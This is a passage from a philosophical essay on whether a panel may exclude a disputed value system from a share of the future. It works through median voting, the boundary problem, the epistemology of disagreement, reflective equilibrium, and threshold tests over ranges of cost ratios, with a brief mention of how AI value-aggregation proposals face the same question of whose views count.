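A vote seems to avoid the question of who is reasonable. Everybody could name a cost ratio, and the panel could adopt the median, the middle value when the ratios are ranked. The median is harder to manipulate than an average. If the adherents of the Ordeal view asked for 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the median would not change.

Suppose there are 100 voters, and each has a credence of 0.3 that the Ordeal view is abhorrent. The view's 40 adherents want a ratio of 0.01, another 25 voters want 1, and the remaining 35 want 10. The median lies between the 50th and 51st ratios from the bottom. Both are 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If the adherents can't vote, 60 voters remain, and the 30th and 31st ratios are both 10, so the threshold is 1/11.

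| Who votes | Number of voters | Median ratio | Threshold p* | Decision at a credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | Include |
| Everyone except the adherents | 60 | 10 | 0.091 | Exclude |
| Everyone except the 35 who want a ratio of 10 | 65 | 0.01 | 0.990 | Include |
| Only the 25 who want a ratio of 1 | 25 | 1 | 0.5 | Include |

Whoever decides whether the 40 adherents may vote also decides whether they get their share, even though nobody has changed their mind about the Ordeal view or the ratio. This decision matters for any credence between the two thresholds, 0.091 and 0.5. At a credence of 0.6, both thresholds would lead to exclusion.

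The median is 1 both when everyone votes and when only the 25 in the middle do, but this is a coincidence of the numbers. If 20 of those 25 had wanted a ratio of 10 instead, the median of all 100 voters would have been 10, and the adherents would have lost even with their votes counted.

The voters can't avoid this problem by first voting on who may vote. If all 100 take part, the other 60 can vote the adherents out, and the adherents will ask why a majority may remove a minority from the electorate. If the adherents can't take part, somebody has already removed them. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that democratic procedures can't solve it, because every democratic procedure needs a group of people to carry it out.

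Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), also finds a circle in the common view that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He avoids the circle by giving a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and accepts that this could let almost everybody vote on almost everything.

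On that principle the adherents should certainly vote, and perhaps so should the minds they want to create, who would vastly outnumber everyone else. The panel would have to appoint proxies for these minds, which don't exist yet and never will if the panel refuses the share. If the proxies vote as the minds would after the ordeal, Ivo will win easily, because 95 in every 100 will say it was worth it. If they vote as the minds would in the middle of it, he may well lose. To instruct the proxies, the panel would have to decide whether what people say while suffering matters more than what they say once they have overcome it. Ann will also complain that a group shouldn't be able to win a vote by promising to create its own supporters.

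As a compromise, Ivo could help to set a ratio for all value systems and then withdraw while others decide how likely his own is to be abhorrent. Similarly, defendants don't sit on their own juries, but people who may one day be defendants do vote for the legislators who write the criminal law. The compromise seems fairer than excluding Ivo from both decisions, and it meets Ann's complaint about people judging their own cases. It wouldn't make anyone impartial about the ratio, however, because people would already know whether their own values are unusual and likely to come under suspicion.

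People planning for advanced AI have faced the same question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wishes agreed. He wanted to begin with all of humanity, partly to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the starting point. Ivo's wishes would then count, although they might change if he knew more.

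Seth Baum replied in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that society has no single combined view for an AI to discover. The AI's designers have to decide at the start whose views count (which Baum calls standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI. Robinson's regress is about which method to trust, but designers who had settled on a method would still have to choose whose views to apply it to. If they told an AI to take the median of the hundred voters' ratios, the Ordeal view would get its share only if they had counted its 40 adherents.

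## Must the disputed values be set aside, or is some circularity acceptable?

Whoever chooses the cost ratio will rely on values that somebody in the dispute rejects. Ivo could therefore demand that Ann set aside her beliefs about suffering until the panel has settled whether they are true. Philosophers who study disagreement have debated a narrower version of this demand, about when people may dismiss an opponent's opinion.

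### The independence principle

Two friends each calculate their equal share of a restaurant bill, including the tip, in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that both should become much less confident in their answers. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* considers what would be wrong with staying confident. The first friend might reason that since the answer is $43, the other friend has made a mistake and her opinion is no reason to worry, but anyone could use the same reasoning to dismiss any number of experts.

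Christensen rules this out with a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, people deciding whether to change a belief shouldn't use the reasoning behind it to assess how reliable an opponent's belief is.

They may still use facts about that reasoning. Suppose the first friend checked the sum several times with a pencil and a calculator, and the other friend says she did the same and still got $45. Two people who are that careful almost never get different answers, so something strange has happened. He knows he is sober and isn't joking, but he can't be as sure about her, so he can reasonably stay confident. He could have worked all this out before the bill arrived, so it doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

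Thomas Kelly has objected that Independence discards evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person correctly arrives at 0.2, an equally reliable colleague arrives at 0.8, and after comparing notes they both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both had to move equally far when only one of them had made a mistake. Christensen replies that Independence only affects what they should make of each other's opinions. The original evidence still gives the colleague who misread it a further reason to move, so his 0.5 is less rational than the first person's. Others have tried to repair the principle. For example, *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples and endorses a reworded version.

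This asks much less of Ann than Ivo does. She may use her beliefs about suffering to work out whether the Ordeal view is abhorrent and how bad a wrongful inclusion would be, but not to dismiss Ivo as a poor judge of suffering. If she finds out that he has never spoken to anyone whom an ordeal broke, she may count that against him, because she can recognise the gap in his evidence without assuming that he is wrong.

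Suppose Ann finds no such gap and decides that Ivo is about as well informed and careful as she is. Her credence is 0.6 and his is 0.02, so she moves halfway, to 0.31. (Christensen doesn't think people should always split the difference, but this example assumes she does.) Ann still votes to exclude, because her threshold is 0.091. If Ben made the same move, he would switch to inclusion. Listening to Ivo can therefore change a vote, but it doesn't bring the judges' ratios closer together.

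### When too little is left

Moral disputes are rarely as self-contained as a dispute over a restaurant bill. In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga described two friends, Ann (not the judge) and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion and about a cluster of related moral, religious and factual questions, such as whether human beings have souls.

If Elga's Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she will still expect Beth to be wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about so many related issues. If Ann also sets aside her views on those issues, Elga thinks there is no longer any fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Similarly, he says, it makes sense to ask what you think of the singer Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, but not apart from your belief that the Earth exists.

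Christensen isn't convinced, because Ann in Elga's example knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which seems enough to form some opinion of Beth's judgment. He also thinks the pressure to reconsider fades gradually as a disagreement widens, whereas Elga's account suggests it disappears at some point.

*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) argues that disagreement gives you less reason to doubt your own view as it widens, because the beliefs you set aside are also the ones you would need to judge that your opponent is as reliable as you are. Vavova considers disagreements about abortion with three people: someone who shares the rest of your moral outlook, someone who shares little of it, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. The disagreement with the first person should worry you most. With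 Clarisse, you have almost no shared moral ground from which to conclude that she is as likely as you are to be right.

This depends on what people should do when they have no independent grounds either way. Christensen distinguishes two rules:

- People must move towards an opponent's view unless they have independent reason to think that they are more reliable.
- People must move towards an opponent's view only so far as they have independent reason to think that the opponent is about as reliable as they are.

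The two rules give different results when somebody disputes nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him so. Nobody can answer him without using beliefs he rejects. Under the first rule, people would have to give up most of what they believe. Under the second, they can keep their beliefs because they have no reason to think he is as reliable as they are. Christensen and Vavova both prefer the second rule. Vavova argues that the first turns a problem about disagreement into general scepticism, which doesn't need a real opponent.

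Ivo is closer to Beth than to Clarisse. He agrees with Ann about lying, theft and cruelty for fun, and he counts the five in every 100 who fail as a loss. Ann therefore has plenty of independent evidence about his judgment, and the second rule gives his opinion some weight. She has less reason to consider the harsher branch of the Ordeal view.

Ann might still hope to discredit Ivo by pointing out how often they disagree. Christensen allows arguments of this kind. In a shorter version of Christensen's example, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, the other 1% are right only 1% of the time, and you have good reason to be sure yours is one of the reliable ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on a yes-or-no question, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. If it also contradicts yours on a second, unrelated question, your confidence in the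 first answer should rise to about 93%, because the stranger probably has one of the bad almanacs. Christensen's original version has seventeen contradictions, after which there is hardly any doubt.

Disagreements count as separate contradictions only if the questions are largely unrelated. Ann and Ivo disagree about comfort, consent, how to bring up children and what the future is for, but nearly all of this comes from one disagreement about what overcoming suffering is worth, so it should count as roughly one contradiction. Ivo may also be as sure that his values are sound as Ann is about hers.

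### Does this protect dogmatists?

Vavova's account has the awkward consequence that people who share most of Ann's beliefs put pressure on her to reconsider, while people who share none of them put almost none. Vavova accepts in a note that moral monsters likewise needn't regard the rest of us as their equals in judgment. Members of the harsher branch could therefore learn that everybody else is appalled by them and not change their beliefs at all. Rejecting more of what other people believe would make them even harder to challenge.

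Vavova raises a related worry, which she calls "epistemic narcissism". If people may rely on their own reasons against a monster, it isn't obvious why they may not do so against a friend. She answers that the theory of disagreement covers only how to respond to evidence that somebody at least as likely to be right disagrees, so it doesn't give people permission to dismiss the monster. If they lack that evidence, what they should believe depends on other rules of rationality. She compares the theory to the rule that people should match their credences to the objective chances, which applies only when they know those chances.

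The philosopher Kieran Setiya doubts that this is enough. He argues that if Ann has no determinate opinion of how reliable a monster is, then what she should believe about the disputed question may be indeterminate too, which is another form of scepticism. Vavova replies that this would follow only if the theory of disagreement were a complete theory of rational belief.

Her reply seems right, but it doesn't tell Ann whether she may stay confident, and Vavova admits that the general theory that would tell her is unfinished. *Empathy, Open-Mindedness and Virtue in Argumentation* rejects the widely held view that people may rely on basic norms that they know the other side rejects, and argues that open-mindedness is a large part of what separates good arguments from bad ones. *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023) argues that people rely on one another's agreement to justify much of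 their moral confidence, so to be consistent they must count disagreement too. If Ann cites the fact that nearly everyone recoils from the Ordeal view as evidence against it, she has to give some weight to those who don't.

Even if Ann is entitled to stay confident that the members of the harsher branch are wrong, that doesn't entitle her to exclude them, because excluding them deprives them of a share of the future, whereas her belief alone takes nothing from them.

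### Reasoning in a circle

If the judges can't set aside everything they disagree about, they will use some disputed values to assess others. Many philosophers think moral reasoning always works this way. People begin with judgments about particular cases and with principles that would explain them. When the two conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, until everything fits together. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described logic in much the same way, saying that people use rules and the inferences they accept to justify each other. He admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and named its result reflective equilibrium.

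Suppose Ann starts with the principle that nobody may create a person who will suffer. She also thinks that ordinary parents do nothing wrong, although every child will suffer at some point. She is surer about the parents, so she narrows the principle to forbid only creating a person *in order* to make them suffer. Then she thinks of a couple who move to a harsh island before having children because they believe that hardship builds character. If she can't condemn them, she will have to revise the principle again, which may weaken the case against the Ordeal view. She might therefore reach a conclusion she didn't expect, even though she has relied only on her own values.

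Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, defends feminist research against critics who fear that researchers with political values will find whatever they want to find. She distinguishes good uses of values from bad ones by whether the values drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. She thinks this happens when people hold their values dogmatically, meaning regardless of the evidence, and that nobody has to hold them that way.

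Her argument requires that there can be evidence about values, which many philosophers have denied. Franco's *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science* connects the ideal of value-free science with the idea, influential in the mid-twentieth century, that value judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Herbert Feigl, for example, wrote in 1950 that people might keep disagreeing about ends no matter how much information they had.

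Anderson finds a contradiction in the critics' position. They accuse feminists of ignoring facts that are inconvenient for their political programme, but no fact could be inconvenient if facts had no bearing on values. She also gives everyday examples of people learning that their values were mistaken. Millions of committed Communists in Eastern Europe lost their faith when they learned what living under Communism was like, and most people discover as they grow up that some of the things they wanted at fifteen weren't worth having. Emotional experiences can be evidence too. Clough, in *Getting to the Point*, notes that the evidence Anderson has in mind is more informal and widespread than scientific findings.

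Ivo could lose his faith in the same way. If he spent a year with people who had come through long illnesses and found that many were exhausted by them, he might stop thinking of overcoming as the best thing in life. People who wouldn't give up their worst years for anything might move Ann in the other direction. Both could change their minds before the panel divides the future.

Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, supports Anderson's project but sets out objections her opponents could raise. They could say that values needn't be dogmatic but often are, because people's self-image and life plans depend on them. The Eastern European example is also unusually favourable to Anderson, since few things are as persuasive as being oppressed. Communists in other countries had newspapers and books, yet many kept believing for decades. Emotions don't reliably correct values either. Millions of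 men with sexist beliefs and whites with racist ones presumably had rich emotional lives, but they mostly didn't feel that anything was wrong.

These are objections to relying on people's openness, but Anderson's criterion could be correct even if people rarely meet it. The objections apply to both sides of the panel. Ivo's admiration for survivors may stop him noticing how bad the suffering is, and Ann's revulsion may resemble the disgust that majorities have often felt towards harmless minorities. Neither could tell whether this was happening just by examining their own feelings.

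### The coherent monster

A perfectly open and consistent person could follow Goodman's and Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium faultlessly and still hold terrible values. The philosopher Sharon Street has discussed an "ideally coherent" Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor whose values are monstrous but fit together without contradiction.

The Ordeal view might even do better than Ann's by this standard. It has one central value and few exceptions, while Ann has separate rules for ordinary parents, the couple on the island and Ivo. There is also little reason to expect longer reflection to bring the two views together. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* maintains that reflective equilibrium probably doesn't make people converge.

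Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, imagines two people, Adele and Betty, with conflicting but fully worked-out moral views. Each knows the standard objections to her view, can answer them, and knows that the other can do the same. At least one of them must have weighed something wrongly, but neither can tell which. Kappel concludes that both should lose confidence in their views, because people don't understand well enough how all the intuitions and arguments behind such a view add up. He allows exceptions, for instance if one of them got her convictions from a source whose authority there is good reason to question.

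The philosopher Simon May, whom Kappel is answering, argues that such doubts don't support a compromise, because a policy halfway between two views needn't be any more likely to be right than either of them. That is a good argument against giving Ivo half of what he asks for just because everyone is unsure. But with an exclusion threshold, doubt alone can decide the matter. If Cara's credence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 after she saw how well Ivo could defend himself, she would switch from exclusion to inclusion, since her threshold is 0.909. The same drop wouldn't change Ann's vote.

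A value system's coherence is only a weak reason to include it. Coherence is more useful for finding mistakes, because someone whose own beliefs contradict each other must be wrong about something.

### Four safeguards

Some circularity is unavoidable, then, and the judges need a way to rule out the worst kinds. The arguments about rigged inquiries and unfair dismissals suggest four safeguards:

- The procedure could have ended in inclusion.
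- No judge counts the same consideration in both the credence and the cost ratio.
- The judges would accept the rule if others applied it to their own values.
- The verdict is the same for every cost ratio within some range.

Under Anderson's criterion, the panel's procedure must be one that could have acquitted the view. This rules out a judge who picks a ratio to get a verdict, but only if acquittal was more than a theoretical possibility. Ann's odds that the Ordeal view is abhorrent are 1.5, and she would include it only if they fell below 0.1. That would take evidence more than 15 times as likely if the view is acceptable as if it is abhorrent, and she ought to be able to describe such evidence in advance. With a ratio of 1,000, she would need evidence more than 1,500 times as likely, and it is hard to think of any moral argument that strong.

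The panel could also test its procedure first on other value systems, such as that of monks who choose a life of cold and hunger. If the procedure excludes everyone who disagrees with the judges, something is wrong with it. Passing this test doesn't prove much, however, because a procedure that accepts most value systems can still be biased against the disputed one.

The ban on counting anything twice is too strict, because a judge's revulsion can properly raise both p and r. It should only stop her from raising the ratio again for something the ratio already reflects. With that correction the safeguard is sound, but the judges mostly have to enforce it on themselves.

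**Would the judges accept the rule for themselves?** Suppose a panel of Ivo's friends has a credence of 0.1 that Ann's value system is abhorrent, because it would deny countless minds the best thing they could have. If they used her threshold of 0.091, they would exclude her value system. She would object that she meant her ratio of 10 for views that involve mass suffering, and that nobody would suffer much if they included hers by mistake. So Ann wouldn't accept a fixed number for herself. She would accept a rule to use whatever ratio fits the stakes, but so would everyone else, because each of them would judge the stakes differently.

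This safeguard also favours high thresholds, because people who imagine facing exclusion will want strong protection and are less likely to imagine being one of the new minds. Judges who have to consider both positions must again compare the two mistakes. Some people would also accept almost any treatment themselves. The British philosopher R. M. Hare worried about a Nazi so sincere that he would agree to die if he turned out to be Jewish. Members of the harsher branch might similarly volunteer for the worst ordeals. Still, the safeguard catches judges who would be outraged to receive the treatment they propose for Ivo, a failing that is probably more common than fanaticism.

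### Testing a range of ratios

The remaining safeguard has the advantage that the judges don't have to agree on a single ratio. They agree on the lowest and highest ratios they will consider and work out the threshold for each. They exclude a value system if their credence is above both thresholds and include it if their credence is below both. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

For ratios from 0.1 to 10, the thresholds range from Ann's 0.091 to Cara's 0.909. A shared credence of 0.97 would therefore settle the case, but the judges' actual credence of 0.6 does not. The table shows the results for other ranges.

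| Ratios considered | Range of thresholds | Credence of 0.05 | Credence of 0.6 | Credence of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.091 to 0.5 | Include | Exclude | Exclude |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.091 to 0.909 | Include | No verdict | Exclude |
| 0.001 to 10 | 0.091 to 0.999 | Include | No verdict | No verdict |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.999 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

When the test gives a verdict, the verdict is strong. Ann, Ben and Cara could each accept exclusion at 0.97 for their own reasons, and a judge who had exaggerated her ratio out of disgust would have affected the result only if that moved the end of the range. The judges can also use the test to tell when more moral argument about the ratio would be pointless.

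But the test takes as given a credence that also depends on disputed values. At Ivo's credence of 0.02, exclusion makes sense only for ratios above 49, far outside the range from 0.1 to 10. If the panel required a verdict that held for everyone's credence as well as everyone's ratio, it would almost never exclude a group that believed in its own values. If it leaves out Ivo's credence, it needs a reason, and under the independence principle the judges can't dismiss him just because he disagrees with them about suffering.

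The choice of range is just as contentious. Suppose the adherents of the Ordeal view propose a ratio of 0.001, because they think wrongly excluding their view would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly including it. The highest threshold then rises from 0.909 to 0.999, so a credence of 0.97 no longer settles the matter. The adherents have changed the result by asking the panel to consider their ratio along with the others, without offering any new evidence about their view.

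The judges could refuse because 0.001 is extreme, but it is extreme only compared with their own ratios. If most people held the Ordeal view, 0.001 might be ordinary and Ann's 10 might look unusual. Refusing because the adherents hold a suspect value system would assume part of the verdict, and refusing because they have a stake in it would raise the question of who has a vote. To avoid choosing a ratio, the judges could announce that, at a credence of 0.97, exclusion makes sense for every ratio above about 0.031, but they would still have to decide whether to act on that when Ivo's ratio is lower.

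A better approach is to ask whether Ivo would accept his own ratio for others. Suppose another group wants 1% of the future for minds that will suffer with no chance of overcoming anything, which Ivo thinks is horrible. If he would exclude the group at a credence of 0.6, the judges can ask why his own view deserves a threshold of 0.999. He may answer that his view, if correct, is worth far more than other views would be. But every group can say that about its own view, and if each then gets a threshold of 0.999, the panel will exclude almost nobody. Unless Ivo can explain why his group is different without assuming that his view is right, the judges have a reason to reject his ratio that doesn't depend on calling the Ordeal view abhorrent.

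But Ivo might be consistent. He might say that shutting people out of the future is so terrible that even the other group should get its share unless the panel is 99.9% sure. The judges can then keep his ratio in the range and accept that the test will hardly ever exclude anyone. Or they can leave his ratio out because they think nobody should take such a risk with other minds' suffering, which is the kind of judgment Ivo asked Ann to set aside.
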